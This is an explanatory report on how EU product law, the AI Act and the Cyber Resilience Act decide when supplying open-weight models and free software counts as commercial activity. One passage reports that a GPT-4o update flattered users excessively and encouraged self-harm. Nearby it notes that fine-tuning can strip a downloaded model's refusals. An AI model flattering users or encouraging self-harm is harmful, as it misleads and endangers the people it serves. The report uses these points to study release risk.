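# Commercial activity tests for open-weight AI models in EU law, and their effects on safety

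## Open-weight releases and the meaning of commercial activity in EU product law

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published such models, mostly for free. European Union law treats them broadly like other products, so suppliers have duties when they supply a model "in the course of a commercial activity". That phrase is easy to apply when a shop sells a kettle, but harder when a company, university or hobbyist posts a file on a public website for free, and it can determine whether whoever posted the file has any duties at all. EU lawmakers took the phrase from the regulation of physical goods, and since 2022 they have been extending it to free software and then to free AI models.

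### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on release decisions, explains that the weights determine which aspects of the input a model gives priority to. Training produces the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file therefore has most of what the developer paid for, and needs only suitable hardware (a lot of it, for the largest models) to run the model.

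Most commercial models stay on their developer's servers. Users and programs reach them through a chat window or an application programming interface (API) and receive only the output. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven release options, ranging from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and API access, to models whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The most open releases also include the training data and code.

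For a regulator, the big change comes when users can download a model instead of accessing it on the developer's server. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, cut off an abuser, tighten the safeguards or shut the service down. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. This loss of control is central to the case that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, makes against publishing the most capable ones.

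*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to illustrate how publishing a model's weights removes the developer's ability to roll it back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies already downloaded. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which stops many casual misusers, but the copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere remain.

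The same difficulty applies to repairs. A company that hosts a model can fix it for every user at once. If it has published the weights, it can only release improved ones, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fix works only where downstream developers choose to install it. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights itself. The developer also cannot ensure that its original precautions stay in place, because anyone can delete a filter bundled with the weights, and further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

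After releasing the weights, the developer can also no longer monitor how the model is used. It has no logs of requests, no customer accounts to check and no way to trace a misuse to a particular user. Tse and colleagues fairly point out that hosted providers can monitor usage but also have a narrow view of what customers do with the answers. The difference in knowledge is therefore one of degree, but the difference in control is more fundamental.

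These losses come from the same openness that makes the models useful. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues identified five distinctive properties of downloadable models, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adopts. Three of them benefit users: wider access, more room to customise, and the ability to adapt and run a model locally. The other two are that the developer cannot withdraw access and cannot monitor or moderate use. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep patient data in the building, but the same arrangement prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot reverse the release.

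People often call all open-weight models "open source", but most are not. An open-source software release includes the source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and pass on the work with few conditions. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the training code, and some attach restrictive terms as well. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with licence conditions and only the code for running them, so specialists typically do not count them as open source. The distinction matters in law because some exemptions depend on the licence. It matters much less for recall, because a licence can forbid a use, but even the strictest cannot bring back weights that people have already downloaded.

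### How duties attach to a product

The EU has no general power to regulate dangerous things. Its product laws rest mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament and Council harmonise national rules so that the internal market works. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, were both adopted in 2024 on that basis. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also cites Article 114. inno3's article series *Open Source and AI* describes laws with this legal basis as primarily about the circulation of products.

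"Making available on the market" means supplying a product for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the recipient pays. "Placing on the market" means making a product available there for the first time. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Making available on the market* takes its wording from the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, and the AI Act uses a close variant. A product must meet the rules in force on the date it is placed on the market, and the manufacturer must have finished the risk assessment and paperwork by then. Compliant goods can afterwards pass from dealer to dealer without going through the process again.

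Supplying a product for free does not by itself exempt it from EU product rules. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on those rules, lists gifts alongside sales, loans, hire and leasing as ways of transferring a product. There must be an offer or agreement between at least two parties, after the manufacturing stage. The rules usually do not cover goods that people make for their own use or goods bound for export.

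Some EU product rules fit downloadable files poorly. Under the Blue Guide, the test for goods sold online is whether the seller targets people in the EU, and a website being accessible from a member state is not enough. Signs of targeting include delivery to EU addresses, payment options for EU customers and the languages on offer. A free model on a worldwide repository involves no delivery or payment, so two of those signs are missing. Product law also lets authorities recall goods that have already reached users, but a recall would have little effect on weights that thousands of strangers have copied.

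### What counts as commercial

Some EU laws that depend on the term "commercial activity" do not define it. In January 2025 Dick Brooks, a contributor to an Eclipse Foundation mailing list on open-source compliance, could not find the term among the definitions in the Cyber Resilience Act and asked whether it simply meant placing on the market. The reply in that thread, *A more positive take on CRA FAQs and flowcharts* (2025), pointed him to section 2.2 of the Blue Guide for the answer.

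The 2022 edition of the guide defines commercial activity as "providing goods in a business related context". Whether a supply meets that definition depends on the case, and the relevant factors include how regularly the supplier provides goods, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. The list ends in "etc.", so other circumstances can count. The guide gives no weights or threshold, and does not explain which product characteristics suggest commercial activity.

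Non-profit organisations may be carrying out a commercial activity if they operate in a business-related context, while occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should in principle not count. These positions are consistent because the test depends on the context of the supply, with no special weight on the supplier's legal form. A non-profit does not distribute its surplus to owners, but it can still have staff, customers, contracts and a catalogue, and it can compete with firms that sell the same thing. If a charity sells refurbished laptops every week, its buyers have the same interest in a safe battery as a shop's customers.

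The Blue Guide's three factors are easy to apply to AI models in extreme cases. A company that publishes a new model every few months to draw developers to its paid services supplies regularly and intends to gain by it. A student who uploads one small model after finishing a thesis looks like the hobbyist. The factors do not clearly settle the case of a research institute that publishes a series of models for free, knowing that companies will build on them. Its regular releases suggest commercial activity, but its intentions perhaps suggest the opposite.

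According to ICAEW (2022), a professional body for accountants, the guide is also not legally binding but is key to interpreting the rules. Its text can change too. Earlier guidance advised that sales between consumers were generally not commercial, but the Commission removed that advice in 2022. In the view of the law firm Cooley (2022), this gives more room to argue that even a private seller on an online marketplace is making a product available.

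### General-purpose models, systemic risk and providers

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing last updated in October 2026. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one general enough to do a wide range of different tasks competently and suitable for building into many other systems. Because that is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a numerical threshold. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the amount of computation used to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

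The compute threshold is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech exceeds it but is not general-purpose, because it can only transcribe. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad.

Commercial considerations also affected where the Commission set the threshold. It had proposed a lower one in its public consultation, when its reference list included several models below 10^23. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained these models only for research, and the Commission decided that they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It removed them from the list and raised the threshold.

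Systemic risk is the Act's term for the dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models: effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through the products built on them. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that safeguards have made it harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. These rules apply regardless of the licence or whether the developer makes money, although nobody becomes a model's provider until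 the model reaches the market.

Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under its own name or brand. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it is based. If a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the developer, not the repository's owner, is the provider. If a consortium commissions a model, the coordinator is usually the provider. Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the Commission's rough threshold is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Most current retraining of open-weight models uses far less.

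The Commission's guidelines give a model's first upload to a public repository for direct download in the EU as an example of placing it on the market. Not every such upload may count, because the Commission says its examples need case-by-case assessment in line with the Blue Guide, and the AI Act's definition refers to commercial activity. A student's upload and a company's upload may therefore have different legal consequences even if they look identical on the repository. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the rules. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

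### Why tie duties to commerce

There are several reasons to apply product law only to commercial activity. A business that earns revenue from a product can use it to pay for testing and documentation, and the prospect of a fine gives it a reason to do so. Commercial suppliers also tend to control the design and components of their products and can change or withdraw them when something goes wrong, whereas contributors to a shared software project may each control only a few lines of code. Commercial suppliers are usually in contact with their users, so they can send updates and warnings and hear about faults, and authorities can trace a defective product back to someone responsible. Volunteers who publish their work for free and without warranty have no revenue to cover compliance costs and little means of defending a lawsuit, so many might stop publishing if the law treated them as manufacturers.

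## The 2022 Cyber Resilience Act draft and the objections of open-source foundations

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act on 15 September 2022. No EU law then covered the security of most hardware and software, and the proposal would have put nearly all of it under the same kind of rules as toys and washing machines. To decide how these rules would apply to software that people give away, the Commission borrowed the commercial activity test from product law.

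### What the draft asked of software makers

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) estimated that cybercrime cost the world €5.5 trillion a year by 2021. The Commission blamed insecure products with inconsistent updates, and buyers who could not tell secure products from insecure ones. It considered covering only hardware and its built-in software, or those plus critical software, but chose to cover all hardware and software. It reasoned that attackers can reach an important system through an unimportant program connected to it.

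The draft covered any product whose foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Manufacturers would have to assess security risks, design their products to address them, ship the products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and keep supplying security updates. They would also have to write technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. They would have to notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a flaw. GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023) notes that fines could reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue.

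The draft let most manufacturers assess their own products. It divided "critical" products into two classes. The more sensitive class required an outside auditor, and the other class required one unless the manufacturer followed a suitable technical standard. The draft defined a manufacturer as anyone who made a product, or had it made, and marketed it under their own name, whether or not they charged for it.

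### The exclusion and its four signs of commerce

Recital 10 of the draft excluded free and open-source software only if it was developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. Recitals form the preamble of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create rules on their own. OpenForum Europe, in *The CRA and Open Source Software* (2023), therefore asked the Commission to move the exclusion into an article and to replace "should" with "shall". The think tank also disliked the exclusion's stated purpose of protecting "innovation or research", because a court might conclude that the exclusion covered little beyond research software.

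The Commission listed what might make a supply of software commercial. Charging a price was the obvious sign and caused little trouble. Software supplied for free could still be commercial, which fits the Blue Guide's treatment of gifts.

Charging for technical support was much more contentious, because it is one of the main ways open-source developers earn a living. NLnet Labs, a non-profit that writes software for the internet's naming and routing systems, depends on donations and paid support. *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act*, which Aertsen wrote for NLnet Labs, concluded that the wording put paid support "firmly in scope". He estimated that one of its programs had 2,000 installations and that 1,400 networks used another, while fewer than ten of these users funded the work. A handful of paying customers could therefore have made the full duties apply to programs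 that thousands of others use for free. The draft made no allowance for non-profits, or for support sold at cost.

The draft also treated providing a software platform through which the manufacturer monetises other services as a sign of commercial activity. This fits a company that gives away an app to sell things inside it. But the Python Software Foundation (2023), in *The EU's Proposed CRA Law May Have Unintended Consequences*, pointed out that hosts of public code may also sell classes or conference tickets, without any control over what businesses do with the code. Sonatype, whose staff run the free package repository Maven Central, also sells optional services and feared that it would have to choose between full compliance and closing the repository. A company that publishes model weights to draw developers to its paid hosting would fit the description more easily than the Python Software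 Foundation or Sonatype.

The last sign of commercial activity was the use of personal data for any reason other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It would have covered free programs that profile their users for advertisers. Because the draft required that the data be used "exclusively" for those purposes, a project that collected personal data to decide which features to build would apparently have counted as commercial too. Objectors mostly did not contest this sign. GitHub's position paper (2023) proposed replacing "commercial activity" with "paid or monetised product", but kept the signs for price, platforms and personal data. It removed technical support, and added that consulting and financial sponsorship were not products either.

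The draft gave these signs as examples of what "might" characterise a commercial activity. The Commission did not say whether one sign was enough, or whether a supplier who showed none could still be engaged in commercial activity. Anyone in doubt had to use the case-by-case factors in the Blue Guide.

### Foundations as manufacturers

Objections to the draft began within weeks, with the Internet Society's *The EU's Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022). *The ultimate list of reactions to the Cyber Resilience Act*, by the Open Source Initiative, counted 18 of the 131 responses to the Commission's draft as sharing the organisation's concerns to some degree, including those of Microsoft, Huawei and the German trade association Bitkom. The concerns therefore extended beyond volunteers, although most respondents apparently did not raise them.

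The Eclipse Foundation's *European Cyber Resilience Act* (January 2023) is the most detailed account of how the draft would affect a foundation. Eclipse is a non-profit that hosts more than 400 open-source projects and gives all the software away, but it assumed that its work would count as commercial because its members are hundreds of businesses, whose employees write much of the code. The software is also ready for companies to use and matches commercial products in quality, and Eclipse's best-known programming tool had not missed a release date in over 15 years.

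These were Eclipse's assumptions, on which it invited corrections, and no authority had ruled on them. They were plausible because they closely followed the Blue Guide's factors. If they were right, punctual releases and good quality oddly made a foundation more likely to have duties, so one with late releases and lower quality would have had a better claim to the exclusion.

Eclipse said that its projects put out several hundred releases a year, and that for each one an officer would have to sign a declaration and the foundation would have to keep the paperwork for at least ten years. The draft also required it to notify users of updates, which it could not do for most of its software because the software does not contact Eclipse after installation or require users to register. Unfinished versions could be released only for a limited testing period, but Eclipse projects leave them online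 indefinitely under licences that permit any use. The foundation could not change those licences because it does not own the copyright. Eclipse had staff and a security team and thought it was better placed than most to comply, but it feared that the obligations would "cripple" it.

The Python Software Foundation sells no software, so it looks less like a business than Eclipse does. In 2023 people were downloading Python more than 300 million times a day, and about ten billion packages a month from the foundation's public index. The foundation feared it could become financially liable for any product containing Python code, and said it would then be unable to keep offering either service to Europeans.

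This fear went somewhat further than the draft. The proposed Act imposed security duties backed by fines, while the Product Liability Directive, which the EU was revising at the same time, covered compensation for damage. The Python foundation had reviewed the two proposals together. The Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) also mixes them in places, by describing the Act as imposing a liability that open-source producers could not disclaim. But the Commission noted in its recitals that a manufacturer who failed to supply security updates might have to pay for the resulting damage, so a foundation that became a manufacturer under one law had reason to worry about the other.

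The draft also gave duties to distributors, which created a further problem for package repositories. Eclipse quoted Brian Fox of Sonatype, who predicted that Maven Central, the Python index and "countless other repositories" would suddenly become inaccessible in the EU. Eclipse called its own list of consequences hypothetical, and Fox's prediction is best read as hypothetical too.

### Volunteers and unknown uses

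Even foundations that accepted the security aims doubted that volunteers could prove compliance. Aertsen thought many projects already met the technical requirements, some of which came from open-source practice, but would have difficulty proving it. Auditors examine companies and their business processes, while many projects are loose groups of people without a legal form, and good programmers are not necessarily good at compliance. The draft required auditors to charge small firms less, but did not explain how to set a fee for a group of individuals, some paid and some not. NLnet Labs expected almost all of its software to fall into the critical classes, but still planned to work towards a CE marking, with money that would otherwise pay for development.

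The draft's requirements were harder to meet in collaborative projects, because the person who publishes a jointly written program usually can't order the other contributors to follow a security procedure, as a company can with its employees. OpenForum Europe argued that the draft suited a single company developing all its code privately, a model it considered typical of the 1990s.

Debian, a volunteer project that assembles an operating system from other projects' code, objected that it could not apply the test because its developers do not track who employs the contributors to that code or who finances it. Debian's *General Resolution* (2023) describes free software as a gift to society and warns that people will give less if they need legal advice first. It also asks for an exemption for small businesses, or at least for people who work alone, because Debian depends on their code and expected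 the Act to put many of them out of business.

Debian's developers were divided over the statement. It beat a milder text, which welcomed the Act and asked for clearer protection of non-commercial developers, by only 72 votes to 67. A third text, which called for a complete exemption for free software, lost to both. The project published the result on 27 December 2023, in Norwood (2023), *Statement about the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, several weeks after negotiators had agreed on a different wording of the Act.

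To certify a product, a manufacturer has to show that it is secure enough for its intended purpose, which requires some idea of who will use it and who might attack it. Writing for the Apache Software Foundation in *Save Open Source*, van Gulik also explained that open-source developers often have no idea how others will use their code, and that open-source licences do not let them restrict its uses. The developer of a small library cannot assess the risks of a hospital device that someone builds with it five years later.

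Eclipse cited Log4j, a free program that records events in other software. Nobody would have expected it to be critical to security, but a vast number of products included it, and a flaw in it caused widespread damage. Eclipse concluded that the burden belongs with the companies that adopt free software, since they have the money to secure it. The Python Software Foundation similarly asked lawmakers to "follow the money" instead of the code. The Open Source Initiative's *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it's dangerous* went furthest on the wording, rejecting "commercial" as the dividing line altogether because one user's commercial use of software is little evidence of its maintainers' motives or income. It suggested that a phrase like "deployment for trade" might replace it.

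Log4j is an awkward case for both supporters and critics of the commercial activity test, because the danger came from how widely companies used the program and had little to do with whether its developers made money.

### Parliament's tests for contributors and donations

The Eclipse Foundation (2023), with Linux Foundation Europe, the Document Foundation and others, released an open letter against the draft on 17 April 2023. Eight days later, Parliament's industry committee debated its own revision. According to Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act, 'Danti' report seeks to avoid placing too much responsibility*, Nicola Danti, the member in charge, aimed to avoid placing too much responsibility on open-source developers.

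The committee's July 2023 report (European Parliament, 2023) made concessions to the foundations. It would have exempted individual contributors from any duties and clarified that hosting open-source software in an open repository does not by itself place it on the market. Selling support at cost would no longer have been a sign of commercial activity. The report also put the commercial activity condition into an article, as the foundations had asked. One of its recitals mentions "models" among the things that people share under open licences.

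But the committee told authorities to look at how people develop a project as well as how they supply it, which made matters worse for many foundations. A fully decentralised project, in which no single company controls what goes into the code, would probably be non-commercial. A project would generally be "of a commercial nature" if its main contributors worked for commercial entities and "such developers or the employer" could control which changes it accepted.

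GitHub read this to mean that any project would have to comply if a company employee had commit rights, the permission to add changes to the code. That reading is too broad, because the test concerned the main contributors. The words "such developers or" were still a problem, because they counted control by the employees themselves as well as by their employers. Van Gulik gave the example of an airline pilot who writes open-source software in his spare time. The pilot works for a commercial entity and may control what the project accepts, although the airline has no interest in it. One pilot would not make a project commercial, but a project run by a few people with ordinary company jobs could count as commercial. Van Gulik proposed that only control by the employers should count, and reported that lawmakers did not adopt the change because they intended to cover foundations.

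Under the committee's rule, a project that accepted donations without seeking a profit would not count as commercial unless the donations came from companies and were "recurring in nature". Projects with recurring company donations would have lost this protection without automatically being classed as commercial, leaving their maintainers unsure of their status. A modest monthly payment from a company would have removed the protection, while a single large one would not, even though regular payments are what let a maintainer give up other work to fix security flaws.

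Critics predicted that these rules would discourage projects from accepting company support, because the duties would fall on the project that received it and the company would owe nothing for having given it. Careful maintainers would have reason to refuse regular sponsorship, and projects might turn away contributors with company jobs. GitHub expected companies to respond by forbidding their staff to contribute, which would leave overworked maintainers with even less help. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act & Free Software* (2023) warned that some non-profit projects might stop completely. Aertsen had seen the same problem in the Commission's original text, and told a mailing list of network operators that it created "a new barrier" for people moving from purely volunteer work to having some income.

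Nobody could test the foundations' predictions, because the draft rules never took effect. OpenForum Europe's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023) reports that negotiators agreed in December 2023 on a test of whether manufacturers monetise the software. The final text also gave some foundations lighter obligations as stewards.

### The case against a blanket exemption

A blanket exemption for open-source licences would have let a company publish its source code, keep selling services around the product and drop its security duties. Tidelift's *Open source and the unintended consequences of the EU's Cyber Resiliency Act* criticised the wording of the Commission's draft but recognised that it was meant to prevent this. The Open Source Initiative's *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* also warned that a complete exclusion would open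 "a significant loophole for openwashing", which means presenting a product as open to gain the advantages of the label. The Initiative wanted lawmakers to exempt the work of developing software in public and keep commercial products in scope.

Lawmakers also wanted to include non-profit foundations to reduce the burden on small European firms that use their code. Van Gulik, a critic of the proposal, reports hearing this on 7 July 2023, when representatives of Apache and the encryption project OpenSSL met EU policymakers. Open-source code often makes up 95% or more of the software a small firm relies on, and the firm is responsible for all of it when it sells a product. Policymakers assumed that compliance would add about 25% to costs. If costs are proportional to the amount of code, a firm that wrote 5 of a product's 100 units of code would face 25 units of extra work, five times the effort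 it put into its own part. If the foundations certified their share, the firm would face only 1.25 units.

Policymakers in Brussels were reluctant to put the duty on whoever sells the product, because small firms would then have to do the work. Their plan would have moved that work to open-source foundations, which earn nothing from those firms' sales. It also assumed that certificates for components add up to proof that the finished product is safe. Van Gulik replied that they generally do not, since the seller must show that the product is safe for its particular customers, and an upstream foundation has no information about them.

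Bert Hubert, a developer, criticised the draft during the negotiations but rejects the idea that openness should bring an automatic opt-out. In berthub.eu's *EU CRA*, written after the final text appeared, he compares software to food. Governments do not regulate how people cook at home, but anyone who feeds larger groups has to meet professional standards, even for charity, because a charity dinner can make people just as ill as a restaurant meal.

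Taken literally, the comparison is an argument against the commercial activity test, because the number of diners matters, not the bill. Hubert himself proposed putting the duty on companies that build free components into their products. In berthub.eu's *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, he proposed that they meet their duty to check components by jointly paying for audits and improvements. Because of Log4j, the Eclipse Foundation also accepted that lawmakers could reasonably bring open-source software into the regulation in some form.

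Hubert's arrangement works where the harm passes through a commercial product, whose maker can inspect, repair or replace a free component. He argued that free software is, with few exceptions, not significant for security if no manufacturer uses it. That may be right for a logging library, but it is much less convincing for an open-weight model, which a person can download and misuse directly.

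## The final Cyber Resilience Act: donations, corporate contributors and stewards, 2023 to 2024

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the Cyber Resilience Act on 30 November 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). They kept commercial activity as the condition for duties, but dropped Parliament's tests of who controls a project and how often companies donate to it. They also explained what the condition means for free software and created a legal role for the organisations that look after it.

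Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in October, and the two institutions signed it on 23 October 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. Manufacturers have had to report exploited security flaws since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027.

### When free software is commercial

The Regulation's articles still define making available on the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Lawmakers explained that phrase only in the non-binding recitals, although OpenForum Europe had asked them to put the open-source exclusion in an article. In the December 2023 compromise, as quoted by OpenForum Europe, supplying free software that its manufacturer does not monetise "is not considered" a commercial activity. The adopted wording is "should not be considered". EU drafters normally use "should" in recitals, so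 the change probably makes no practical difference.

Recital 15 keeps the signs of commercial activity from the 2022 draft but narrows most of them. Charging a price still counts. Charging for technical support counts only if the price exceeds the actual costs, which helps non-profits like NLnet Labs that are partly funded by support contracts. Using personal data counts only if users must accept it to use the software, so a project that collects optional usage statistics to plan new features no longer shows this sign. Running a platform through which the manufacturer monetises other services is now an example of a broader sign, "an intention to monetise". These signs still only "might" characterise a commercial activity, and the lawmakers did not say how many are needed.

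They also added a new sign of commercial activity, accepting donations that exceed the cost of designing, developing and providing the product. The next sentence of the recital makes this much narrower, because accepting donations without intending to make a profit should not count as commercial. The two sentences are consistent if a surplus is a reason to check for commercial activity and the recipient's intention determines the result. For example, a project that spends €20,000 a year, receives €30,000 in donations and keeps the difference for next year's work has a surplus but no intention to profit.

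An individual developer who lives on donations is in a harder position, because the recital does not specify whether the developer's own income counts as a cost or a profit. Readers asked Bert Hubert, the developer who had criticised the earlier draft, about this, and he wrote on berthub.eu that he was not qualified to answer. He thought it would be safer for a non-profit to own the software and pay the developer a salary, but he was not entirely sure about that either.

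Under Recital 16, public bodies can similarly supply software as part of a service without this counting as commercial activity, if the fee only covers the service's running costs. Under Recital 17, the Regulation should be applied in a way that takes account of how open-source projects work, but the recital does not specify what this requires.

### Funding, contributors and regular releases

Recital 18 contains most of the answers to the foundations' objections. It applies to free and open-source software, meaning software whose source code is public and whose licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft*, a commentary on the December text, points out that this definition covers software that a company writes privately and then publishes under such a licence. The definition does not mention private bodies such as the Open Source Initiative,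 which maintains its own list of approved licences. A developer who gives software away but restricts who may use it cannot rely on recital 18, only on the general test.

The central rule is that supplying free and open-source software should not count as a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. The lawmakers wanted "a clear distinction between the development and supply phases", so the circumstances of development, including its financing, should not affect whether the supply is commercial. A company can spend millions developing a program, and supplying it is still non-commercial if the company earns nothing from it.

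For a component that other manufacturers build into their products, the test is whether its original manufacturer monetises it, regardless of what the others earn. Hubert gives the example of libwebp, an image library that Google maintains and that needed an urgent worldwide security update. He concluded that the Regulation does not apply to libwebp itself, because Google does not monetise it. Google does monetise its Chrome browser, which uses libwebp, so it has to check the library as part of its duties for Chrome.

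Under Recital 18, the fact that manufacturers fund a project or contribute code to it should not "in itself" make the project commercial. This is weaker than the rule on financing, under which authorities should disregard the funding altogether. An authority might rely on "in itself" to argue that it can still weigh corporate funding together with other facts. This could matter where a company pays for a free library and also sells something that works with it. The better reading is probably that the authority should ask whether the company earns from supplying the library, because that is the purpose of separating development from supply.

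Under the Blue Guide, regular supply points towards commercial activity, so the Eclipse Foundation feared that its punctual releases would count against it. Under recital 18 of the final Act, regular releases should not be enough on their own to make the supply commercial, so keeping to a release schedule is no longer much of a legal risk for free software.

The rule for non-profit organisations is ambiguous. Their "development" of free and open-source software should not count as commercial if they use all earnings after costs for non-profit objectives. Hubert takes this to mean that a non-profit may make money from its software if it spends the money on its mission. The lawyer August Bournique likewise concludes in *The Cyber Resilience Act*, slides for a 2024 meeting of network operators, that non-profits can sell free software on these terms. This reading is plausible, but the same recital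 separates development from supply, and selling software is supply. A strict authority could accept that a non-profit's development work is non-commercial and still treat its paid edition as a product on the market.

People and companies who only contribute code to a free product fall outside the Regulation, as long as the product is "not under their responsibility". This protects the airline pilot in van Gulik's example while he sends improvements to someone else's project. If he runs the project himself, he has to rely on the monetisation rule. The lawmakers did not define responsibility, and many projects share it among several people.

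Package repositories were another major worry in 2023. Under recital 20, merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as making it available on the market.

### Why the test moved from funding to supply

In its 2023 report, Parliament's industry committee based the test for commercial activity on who wrote the code and who paid for it. The test in the final text depends mainly on whether the supplier earns money from the software when it reaches users. The Open Source Initiative had asked lawmakers to exclude everything before commercial deployment, and to make only those who benefit commercially from that deployment responsible for the CE marking. The Initiative reports in *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!* that lawmakers accepted this recommendation.

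The change also makes the test easier to apply. A project like Debian often does not know who pays for the code it distributes, but a supplier knows whether it charges for the software, sells services through it or requires users' data. A funding test can also change a project's status when a sponsor joins or leaves, even if the software and its users stay the same.

Under the final text, a company can also pay a maintainer every month without making the project commercial, which addresses critics' fear that projects would refuse company support.

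Sellers must get a CE marking for the whole product, including open-source code they often know little about. In *Update on EU Software Regulation*, van Gulik cites an impact analysis that put the extra development cost at around 30%. In 2023 lawmakers considered moving some of this work to the foundations to spare small firms, but the final text leaves it with the firms. The software entrepreneur Stefane Fermigier was much less pleased with this result than the foundations were. In *Lost in Legislation* (February 2024), he described a "profound misalignment" between policymakers and the groups that would bear the burden, including small and medium-sized firms.

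The Regulation offers sellers some help. The Commission may set up voluntary programmes to certify the security of free software. Users, public authorities or manufacturers that build the software into their products could pay for these attestations. A manufacturer that discovers a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component, and must share any fix it has written. In *What I learned in Brussels*, Aertsen compares this to "copyleft", the licence condition that requires people who distribute modified software to publish their changes.

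The Act also lets companies that sell open-source products in the "important" categories skip third-party audits and assess the products themselves, provided they publish the technical documentation. A Commission official argued in 2024 that a third party does not need to vouch for open-source software because anyone can inspect it, but this assumes that someone competent does.

If millions of people download a free program directly and its developer earns nothing from it, nobody has a manufacturer's duties for it. The same reasoning would cover a developer that spends heavily to train an AI model and gives away the weights without planning to earn from them, although the Commission did not address the status of model files until its 2026 guidance.

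### What a steward is

Without a separate category, the final text would have left foundations like Eclipse and Apache with no duties, although much of the software industry depends on their projects. Lawmakers therefore created the "open-source software steward". Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to provide systematic and sustained support for developing specific free and open-source products "intended for commercial activities". The steward must also ensure the viability of those products.

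Each part of this definition excludes someone. A lone maintainer cannot be a steward, however important the project, because an individual is not a legal person in this sense. A company that makes a single donation does not provide sustained support, and a club that maintains a game for its own members does not intend it for commercial use. Some early summaries missed these limits. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* included people working independently among the stewards, and Bournique's slides classed stewards as manufacturers, which the definition rules out.

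Under recital 19, support includes hosting code or a collaboration platform, and governing or steering a project. The recital also covers entities that publish free software "in a business context", so stewards need not be foundations. It refers to those "acting as" stewards or manufacturers, which suggests that an organisation can have different roles for different products. On that reading, Google could be the manufacturer of Chrome and the steward of libwebp, but Article 3(14) does not settle this.

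Recital 19 also gives one indication that a software component is intended for commercial use, which is that manufacturers who build it into their products regularly fund it or contribute to its development. Parliament's committee had wanted projects that received recurring company donations to lose their protection from the full duties. In the final text, regular corporate funding instead helps to establish that the foundation supporting a project is a steward, which has much lighter duties.

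### What a steward must do

Article 24 gives stewards three groups of duties. The first is to have a cybersecurity policy and document it in a way that others can verify. The policy must "foster" secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting by developers. It must also cover how the project records and fixes vulnerabilities, and promote sharing information about them in the open-source community. Because the duty is to foster security, the steward does not guarantee that the software is secure. This suits foundations, which generally cannot give orders to the volunteers and company employees who write the code.

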